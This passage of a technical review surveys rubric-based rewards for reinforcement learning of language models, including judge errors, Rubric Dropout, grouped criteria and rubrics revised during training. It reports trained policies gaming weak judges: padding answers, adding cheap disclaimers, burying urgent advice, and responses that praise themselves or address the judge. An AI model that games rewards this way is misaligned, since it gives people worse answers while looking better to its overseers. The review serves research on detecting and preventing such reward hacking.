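| Crediting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Advises fluids and says how often to offer them | "Give her plenty to drink." |
| Treating something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | States that 39 °C alone is not usually a reason to go to hospital | Advice on home care that never mentions hospital |
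| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Names difficulty breathing as an urgent sign | "Colds can give children a blocked nose." |

The most common error, at 32.9%, was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the response met only one part. The grading instructions already required the response to meet the whole criterion, so repeating that more firmly may not help much. Splitting the criterion in two is more promising, because the judge then has to grade each part separately.

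The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of responses that the judges already misgraded when training began, rather than exploiting a new kind of loophole. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a judge's weaknesses before training by checking its verdicts on compound criteria and on claims that a response only implies.

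### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a cheaper signal for when to stop training, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It measures how close the policy's ordinary answers are to the answers it gives when given the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt.
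2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all answers.

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}})$$

Suppose a typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln(0.45/0.60), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A value near zero means the policy would write much the same answer without seeing the rubric.

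In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked. In the weak medical runs at three policy sizes, using the gap to decide when to stop training gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's. Stopping at the weak judge's peak gave a score 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The gap was clearly the better guide, but the difference was small.

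In the runs with the weak judge, answers written with the rubric kept scoring between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine, so a decline in those answers does not explain why the gap closed. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score of any trained policy without it. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so it mainly lacked the ability to anticipate them.

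The gap can't be used to detect a poor rubric, because its target is the set of answers written with that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even as the answers got worse by another measure.

### When an accurate judge rewards a worse answer

For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

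| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The strong judge reduced the damage. In separate ratings by one panel member, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one. In science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. But the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

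These ratings were tougher on long answers because the panel was instructed to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a short, accurate one. The correctness scale also counted the number of false claims rather than their proportion, so an answer with five errors among fifty claims got a lower rating than one with a single error among ten. This matters because the trained answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The policy may have made more mistakes largely by saying more, though a parent would still have more false statements to act on.

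The panel preferred the original model less strongly on HealthBench prompts. The panel's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and completeness again improved while correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Answers to these prompts grew by only about two thirds, which is consistent with excess length accounting for much of the loss.

### What the rubrics pay for

To look for an explanation in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two types. Presence criteria reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail.

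| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer and rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Only 3.6% of the weight went to criteria that required the judge to check whether the content was true.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A good answer needs only one sentence, saying that the injury usually happens between the ages of one and four, most often at two or three. The rubric has 16 criteria, including ones that require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and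 two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Other criteria require the answer to be brief and focused. Even if the grader judged every criterion correctly, the one-sentence answer would fail most of them.

Adding a criterion against false statements weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, close to the average number for RubricHub's medical prompts, and one requires the response to contain no errors. The first error lowers the reward by 1/30, and further errors have no effect. Adding a paragraph that meets two more criteria but introduces the first error therefore still raises the reward by 1/30.

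This explanation is plausible but unproven. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53 among answers to the same prompt, while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are only correlations and suggest testing the cause by changing the weights or adding negative criteria. They did one training run per setting and used language models to grade the results, so their findings could partly reflect chance or errors that the grading models share.

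### Whether the weighted sum is to blame

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, a data company whose staff also wrote much of *Rubric Dropout* and helped write *Rubrics as Rewards*, so evidence from outside the company is useful. Yang, Guo and colleagues describe CHERRL, a 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge and detected when the policy began to exploit them. Researchers who plant a bias know which credit is undeserved without needing a second judge, but they don't learn how often ordinary judges have such biases.

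*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and proposed a different cause. It trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts in three separate runs, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

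| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge's single score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which required the response not to bury the referral in text.

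According to the paper, this happens because a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision. Reminding a parent to offer water can earn as many points as correctly judging whether the child needs a doctor, though it takes much less skill. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the steps of a clinical protocol. A response gets a dimension's weight only if it meets every criterion in that dimension. Each dimension also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

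The earlier rubric for the two-year-old shows the difference. Put the two Essential criteria and the warning about aspirin in one group, with a total weight of 2.9, and fluids and comfort in another, with a weight of 1.0. The same four responses then score as follows:

| Response | Reward, weighted sum | Reward, grouped | Advantage, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.36 |
| Brief but safe | 0.74 | 0.74 | +0.56 |
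| No warning signs | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.96 |
| Recommends aspirin | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.96 |

Grouping the criteria puts the brief, safe answer above the two dangerous ones. It also makes partial progress harder to reward. If a response has an independent 30% chance of meeting each of three criteria, it earns credit for the group less than 3% of the time. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one dimension, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of responses, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those groups.

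The experiments show that aggregation matters, but not that it is the whole cause. The best reward recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and the policy still scored far below the untrained model. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The reward still adds up scores across dimensions, so the policy can gain by writing more if the extra text completes another dimension. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while both grouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5. Much of the loss could therefore still come from rubrics that omit important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

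Other changes helped less. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length alone can't explain the loss. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection ended at 66.3, above the untrained model, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than the prompts or answers.

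The study also gives reason for caution about judges that grade without a rubric. In medicine, both of its judges preferred the untrained model, one on 65.7% of pairs and the other on 93.6%. In science, one preferred the untrained model on 1.2% of pairs and the other on 90.3%, so the conclusion would have depended on which judge was used. A developer needs at least two such judges from different model families, and should ask people to settle the cases where the judges disagree.

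### Testing the reward before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also includes a test that requires no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
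| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so changes of that size are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, a response could lose its key recommendation, mention one more item and score much higher. Any developer can run this test on a few hundred prompts, using only the judge's time, to see which behaviors the reward would reinforce.

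Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, go further and repair each rubric before training. One of their examples is a question about the capital of France. The generated rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets the full reward. Their system looks for such gaps in a loop:

1. A model writes an answer that it expects to pass every criterion despite a serious fault.
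2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets the full reward, a separate model checks whether the fault is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. If so, another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics identified the better one 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the originals. Writing a faulty answer was important, because accuracy rose to only 71.7% when a model just described possible faults. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66.

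Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Training on these rubrics raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 33.6%, while training on the original rubrics raised it to 30.2%. But the researchers did not track a gold score through training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. The attacks are also based on a language model's guesses about weaknesses. A policy in training produces far more answers and may find other weaknesses.

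### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues leave the rubric as written and change which parts of it count at each step. They first showed that the gold score rises and then falls with rubrics, as it does with learned reward models. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult conversations with different rubrics. The gold score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

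A model can more easily learn to exploit a criterion that counts at every training step. If a tidy summary at the top satisfies "well organised" on every prompt, training reinforces the habit each time. Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is kept. The judge already grades all the criteria in a single call, so the method adds almost no computation.

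When the trainer leaves criteria out of the rubric, it must leave out the same ones for every response to a prompt. Suppose two identical responses omit only the advice on fluids. If the first is graded without the fluids criterion, it gets full marks, while the second, graded with it, loses some. If these two were the whole group, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1 for the same text. When both are graded on the same criteria, they get the same score. The trainer then draws a new selection of criteria at the next step.

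Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, dropout does not change which responses score higher on average. It mainly adds noise, and it adds more when a response's lead depends on fewer criteria. Suppose one response beats its group's average by one weighted point on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5 for the first and about 0.16 for the second. Broad improvements therefore give the policy a steadier signal than tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

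| Policy and domain | Peak gold score, full rubric | Peak, 50% dropout | Late gold score, full rubric | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9% | 28.8% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2% | 63.4% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
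| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3% | 52.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. Dropout slowed the decline in most runs but did not stop it. Stopping the ordinary 8-billion-parameter science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points more than dropout's late average. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't obtain gold scores often and may miss the peak.

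The medical gains are also less certain than the science ones. Most settings were run only once, but the researchers ran 50% dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The late score was 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, which is about the same as the 23.2% without dropout. Differences of two or three points could therefore be chance. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be chance, but it also comes from one run.

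Rubrics often contain several criteria that are nearly the same. If three criteria all reward a step-by-step layout and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, the reward for that layout disappears only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which raises the figure to 50%. It improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two runs for each method, and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair.

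Removing too many criteria lowered the late medical score, which was 27.7% with 60% dropout and 28.2% with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate responses in a group, instead of dropping criteria at random, resulted in a score of only 27.0%. The policy may be learning to exploit those same criteria.

### Choosing among the remedies

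Using a more accurate judge should usually be the first step, since it improved both the rubric scores and the ratings made without rubrics. The judge doesn't have to be the largest available. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 90.4% of medical criteria and 90.8% of science criteria, less than two percentage points below the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Negative criteria are the most direct way to cover a known gap in a rubric. RIFL, a method from He and colleagues, adds the same ones to every rubric to penalise familiar failures, while Huang and colleagues derive theirs from observed exploits. Someone has to write these criteria, and the judge has to recognise a fault that may take many forms. In a weighted sum, the policy can also offset the penalty with points from other criteria, so serious faults need to veto the whole score or cancel the points from a group of criteria.

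No study has compared all these remedies on the same model and rubrics. They address different problems, so a developer can combine them by repairing the rubric, testing it with deliberate edits, training with the best affordable judge, and using dropout if training has to run for long. None of them changes the criteria once training starts, so the developer still has to watch for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

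| Warning sign | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The training score rises but a better judge's score does not | Grade the same responses against the same rubrics with a stronger judge from another model family, every 20 to 25 steps |
| More of the new credit is wrong | Exploitation rate, with people checking a sample of the disputed criteria |
| The policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires | Self-internalization gap: stop when it no longer moves towards zero |
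| The rubric score improves while the answers get worse | Comparisons with the starting model by at least two judges that can't see the rubric, and by people |
| Important advice is missing or buried | Criteria from experts that play no part in training, and the position of the key advice in the response |
| Answers become padded | Average length, number of claims and false claims per answer, and the share of responses that reach the length limit |
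| The policy adds content without avoiding faults | Separate scores for presence and absence criteria |
| The reward pays for superficial additions | Changes in reward when someone adds a bare term, inserts a needless recommendation or deletes the key advice |
| Answers to different questions follow one template | Policy entropy and the frequency of repeated openings and headings |
| Responses praise themselves or address the judge | A regular reading of the responses with the highest rewards |

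## Behaviour a fixed rubric does not cover, and rubrics revised during training

A rubric written before training may not fit the responses the policy produces hundreds of updates later. Those responses may have faults or merits that the rubric doesn't list, or they may all meet the same criteria, which then no longer distinguish between them. Several research groups have therefore tried revising rubrics during training.

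Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the unlisted faults and merits with a chemistry question about how to test a reaction for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses explain that calcium carbonate forms. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. The researchers consider the first addition useful and the second irrelevant, but both responses get full marks, so training on this rubric does not favour either one.

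### When every response meets the same criteria

A criterion is saturated when every response in a group meets it. It then adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and all 16 responses to a prompt meet nine of them. If 12 responses also meet the tenth, their reward is 1.0 and their advantage is +0.58. The other four have a reward of 0.9 and an advantage of −1.73. The advantages would be the same if the tenth criterion were the whole rubric.

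When responses differ only on the tenth criterion, the whole update for that prompt depends on it. That is harmless if the criterion is important and the judge grades it well, but not if it merely asks for section headings. Judging mistakes also matter more when the responses are otherwise equal. If all 16 responses meet all ten criteria and the judge wrongly fails one response on one criterion, that response gets an advantage of −3.87.

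*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in a writing task as the share of groups in which every response got the same score. It used fixed rubrics to score responses from before training and after 120 steps. Saturation rose from 18.8% to 53.1% with yes-or-no criteria but fell from 50.0% to 34.4% with graded scores. A developer may therefore be able to delay saturation by scoring the same criteria on a finer scale.

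A criterion can also appear saturated by chance. If the policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, all eight responses in a group will meet it about 66% of the time. A method that retires a criterion after one perfect group will therefore retire some that the policy still sometimes fails.

### Finding new criteria by comparing responses

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, leaves the original criteria in place and adds new ones. At each training step, it does the following for every prompt in the batch:

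1. Sample responses from the current policy and from a control policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Pair them up and show each pair to another language model, together with the existing rubric. Ask for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, written as new criteria with positive weights.
3. Merge the new criteria that overlap.
4. Add the rest to the rubric, grade the responses against the enlarged rubric and compute the advantages.
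5. Update the policy.

The researchers used o3-mini to write the criteria and compared eight pairs of responses per prompt, which yielded about eight new criteria. They told o3-mini to look for attempts to game the rubric and to base every criterion on something in one of the two responses, not on its own knowledge. The published algorithm starts each step with an empty list of additions, so a new criterion lasts for one update unless o3-mini proposes it again.

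For the limewater question, the model might add two criteria worth 3 points each, one for stating how specific the test is and one for avoiding irrelevant detail. The response with the remark about specificity would then get 15 out of 15 points, and the one with the remark about solubility would get 9. In a group of two, their advantages would change from 0 and 0 to +1 and −1.

### What the bound shows

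Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in the policy's update. They assume that the true reward U is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, while the training reward R includes only those in the rubric:

$$U = w_E \cdot f_E + w_I \cdot f_I \qquad\qquad R = w_E \cdot f_E$$

Each f is a list of ones and zeros recording which criteria a response meets, and each w holds their weights. E marks the criteria in the rubric and I the missing ones. If g is the gradient that each reward gives, then

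$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{E\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the missing criteria's weights. If two criteria are missing and each has a weight of 3, adding one of them halves the bound.

The last steps of the published proof contain two equalities that should be inequalities. The variance of U − R is at most its mean square, and the root of this mean square is at most ‖w_I‖₁. The result still holds with these corrections. The bound can also be halved, because U − R varies over a range no wider than ‖w_I‖₁, so its standard deviation is at most ‖w_I‖₁/2.

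The assumptions limit what a developer can conclude. A true reward that only adds up criteria leaves out vetoes, such as the one on recommending aspirin. Both rewards use the same f_E, which is correct only if the judge grades the listed criteria without error. The gradients also omit GRPO's clipping and its division by the standard deviation. Above all, the new criteria must belong to the true reward and have the right weights. Adding a mistaken criterion with a weight of 3 can raise the bound by as much as leaving out a genuine one of the same weight.

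### Results against human-written rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues repeated their earlier training on human-written rubrics, this time with added criteria. In one variant, o3-mini wrote these criteria based on a single response from the starting model instead of a pair.

| Measure | Human-written, fixed | Added from single responses | OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control |
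|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 46.4% | 48.1% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0% | 29.4% | 31.5% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 52.4% | 51.1% | 55.7% | 56.5% |
| Rubric score, general prompts | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Rubric score, expert prompts | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Win rate over starting model, expert prompts | 51.8% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2% | 33.6% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
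| GSM8K | 79.9% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 80.5% |

The paper's text attributes the 55.0% on AlpacaEval to the version that uses the starting model, but its results table lists that figure under the version that uses the previous policy. The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval is the largest on a public benchmark, but it shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for length, so longer answers seem to account for much of it. The gain on Arena-Hard is 4.1 points. The gains on the other two public benchmarks could easily be chance, since 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions and 0.6 points on GSM8K is about eight of its 1,319.

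The rubric scores are more informative than their size suggests because the test rubrics contain only human-written criteria. The policies got better at meeting these criteria even though part of their reward came from other criteria.

The comparison with single responses helps separate the effect of comparing responses from the effect of tracking the policy's changes. The starting model never changes, so a developer could write criteria based on its single responses once, before training. These criteria produced nearly the whole gain in the general rubric score, but only 1.7 of the 8.6 points gained on AlpacaEval, and scores fell on Arena-Hard, GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K. Comparing responses therefore seems to help, but it is less clear that tracking the policy's changes does. Comparing the current policy with the previous one worked about as well as comparing it with the starting model, even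 though the previous policy is only one update behind and so can reveal almost nothing about how responses have drifted since training began.

### Research questions and changing evidence

Criteria are especially hard to write in advance for some tasks, such as deep research, where a model searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. A rubric writer who hasn't done the same searches may not know what a good answer should contain. In *DR Tulu*, first released in November 2025, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deep research questions with rubrics that change during training.

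Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's responses to a question, along with the documents retrieved for them, and writes more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant information that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria penalise faults, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look precise. Because GPT-4.1 can combine the results of several searches, it has information that the policy lacked when writing any single response.

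To keep the rubric short, the system removes added criteria on which all responses score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
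| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

The gains of 6.4 to 16.0 points are large, and the model's average was slightly above that of OpenAI's commercial system. But the gains measure the effect of the whole reinforcement-learning stage, which also had separate rewards for format, searching and citations, and they don't show how well a fixed rubric would have done.

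Ranking criteria by the spread of their scores can put a vague criterion above one that catches a rare but serious fault. If one response in 16 gives dangerous advice, scores on a criterion against that advice have a standard deviation of 0.24. If a criterion is so vague that the judge grades it like a coin toss, the standard deviation is about 0.5. It is therefore safer to include criteria against rare but serious faults among the permanent ones.

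### Telling excellent responses from good ones

The responses a reviser compares determine what kind of criteria it finds. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria by contrasting varied, high-quality responses that already get high rewards, according to *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

When a parent asks about a two-year-old with a temperature of 39 °C, comparing a good answer with a terrible one might yield the criterion "names signs that need urgent help", which every decent answer meets. Comparing two good answers might show that one puts the most urgent sign in its opening lines and the other puts it at the end. A criterion about where that sign appears still separates responses late in training, when terrible ones have become rare. Grading also needs to be most accurate for the best responses, because GRPO makes whichever responses score highest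 more likely.

### Three designs from 2026

Between June and October 2026, researchers published three methods that differ in how much of the reward they change.

| Method | Who writes new criteria | How often | What it retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini, from pairs of responses | Every step | Its own additions, after one update |
| *DR Tulu* | GPT-4.1, from all responses and search results | Every step | Added criteria with the least spread |
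| *EvoRubrics* | A generator trained alongside the policy | Every step | The whole rubric |
| *RARE* | GPT-5.4, from eight responses | When all eight get full marks on a criterion | Up to three such criteria |
| *EvoRS* | GPT-5.4, from recent responses and scores | Every five steps | Any part of the reward that a tested replacement improves |

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator as well as the policy. Both use the same base model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a question and the generator writes four rubrics. A judge grades every answer against every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score.

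The generator's own reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its rubric spreads the four answers' scores
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how similar the rubric is to one written by physicians
- how much the policy's answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them using the generated one

On HealthBench's difficult conversations, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 20.8 with this method and 15.8 with the physicians' fixed rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 23.0 and 20.5, respectively. Each score comes from one run. The generator sees only the question, so it can adapt to the policy only through its own training. With that training switched off, the resulting policies were still better than those trained with the physicians' rubrics, but worse than those trained with the full method. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something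 other than adaptation, perhaps from averaging four rubrics.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes much smaller changes. It replaces a criterion only when all eight responses get full marks on it, and the new criterion keeps the same maximum score. In one example, all eight film scripts included the elements the user had asked for, so the replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. A script that turned out to be about a ghost representing fear of failure got no marks on it, because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

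They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write video scripts and averaged the results over four runs:

| Reward used in training | Script quality out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| Replacements reward a desired quality | 74.0 |
| Replacements mix both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements penalise an observed flaw | 75.8 |

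Penalising flaws gained 3.8 points over the matching fixed rubrics, about twice the gain from rewarding desired qualities. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that generated rubrics give little weight to avoiding faults. On two other sets of writing and general tasks, the improvement over fixed rubrics was small, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5, with one run each.

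Saturation in a single group was a weak reason to retire a criterion. Tian and colleagues sampled fresh scripts for 940 revisions at the end of the first pass through the data. The retired criteria again left room for improvement in 44% of cases, compared with 53% for their replacements. About 13% of individual scripts missed full marks on at least one retired criterion. A developer could wait for several perfect groups in a row before retiring a criterion, or keep retired criteria at no extra weight to check whether the policy still meets them.

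Li and colleagues let GPT-5.4 change the criteria and how the reward scores and combines them. For example, if a response invents statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its average score, while a separate penalty can lower it a lot. GPT-5.4 proposes several changes, and the system tries each one on the same saved responses. The system adopts a change only if the change corrects the problem without disturbing the scores of sound responses.

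Their method scored an average of 57.0 across three judges on WritingBench, compared with 56.5 for the best fixed rubrics. The difference was much larger in role-play, at 65.7 against 60.0. Training on fixed rubrics had left the policy slightly worse at role-play than the untrained model, which scored 60.9. When only the criteria could change, the role-play score was 61.2, so most of the gain there depended on also being able to change the scoring and the way the scores were combined.

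### Earlier methods in other researchers' hands

The later papers also tested earlier revision methods, adapted to their own tasks:

| Tested by | Method | Task | Best fixed rubrics | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | OnlineRubrics | Medicine, 4 billion parameters | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | OnlineRubrics | Medicine, 8 billion | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| Tian and colleagues | *DR Tulu*'s method | Video scripts | 72.8 | 70.4 |
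| Li and colleagues | *DR Tulu*'s method | Writing | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Li and colleagues | *DR Tulu*'s method | Role-play | 60.0 | 59.6 |

Revision did not beat the best fixed rubrics in any of the five. All the testers were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune these versions carefully. The adaptations also changed important details. Ding and colleagues let new criteria accumulate, whereas Rezaei and colleagues' algorithm starts a new list at each step. If a rubric begins with ten criteria and gains forty of equal weight, the original ten carry only a fifth of the total weight. In script writing and role-play, the *DR Tulu* method has no search results to learn from. Even so, the table shows that adding criteria during training doesn't reliably help, and that how a system keeps, weights and discards them can decide the result.

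### The reviser's preferences

When a model writes criteria during training, its preferences and mistakes become part of the reward, usually without anyone reading the criteria first. The limewater example shows how easily this happens. A criterion that rewarded the claim that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky would teach the policy something false, because sulphur dioxide does too.

Rezaei and colleagues' examples also include the chemistry task mentioned earlier, making a ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal. The expert's rubric has positive weights totalling 51. OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth 43 points, so o3-mini contributed nearly half of the positive weight. Some additions repeat the expert's criteria, such as using glyoxal and naming chemicals correctly, so those points count twice. Others reward an economic analysis, a purification strategy and advice on producing the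 molecule at larger scale, while one rewards a concise answer. Several are also too vague for a judge without knowledge of the chemistry, including the most heavily weighted one, which rewards a mechanistically plausible synthesis.

Rezaei and colleagues' safeguard, the instruction to base criteria on the responses, prevents wholly invented requirements, but o3-mini still decides which differences are improvements. The later methods restrict the reviser in other ways. Ding and colleagues reward similarity to physicians' rubrics. Without the similarity reward, their 4-billion-parameter policy still improved on HealthBench, to 18.9, but its score on another set of medical questions fell from 15.1 before training to 11.3.

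*Rubrics on Trial* describes the most direct safeguard, though it applies before training. Yang, Pan and colleagues first tested whether language models can tell a good rubric from a bad one. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two models to pick the better version, first by reading the rubrics and then by comparing responses written to fit each one.

| Source of rubrics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from text | From responses | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from text | From responses |
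|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

In most cases, a model that read only the rubrics chose the harmful version more than half the time. A criterion that sounds sensible can still make responses worse, so accepting new criteria on their wording alone is a considerable risk.

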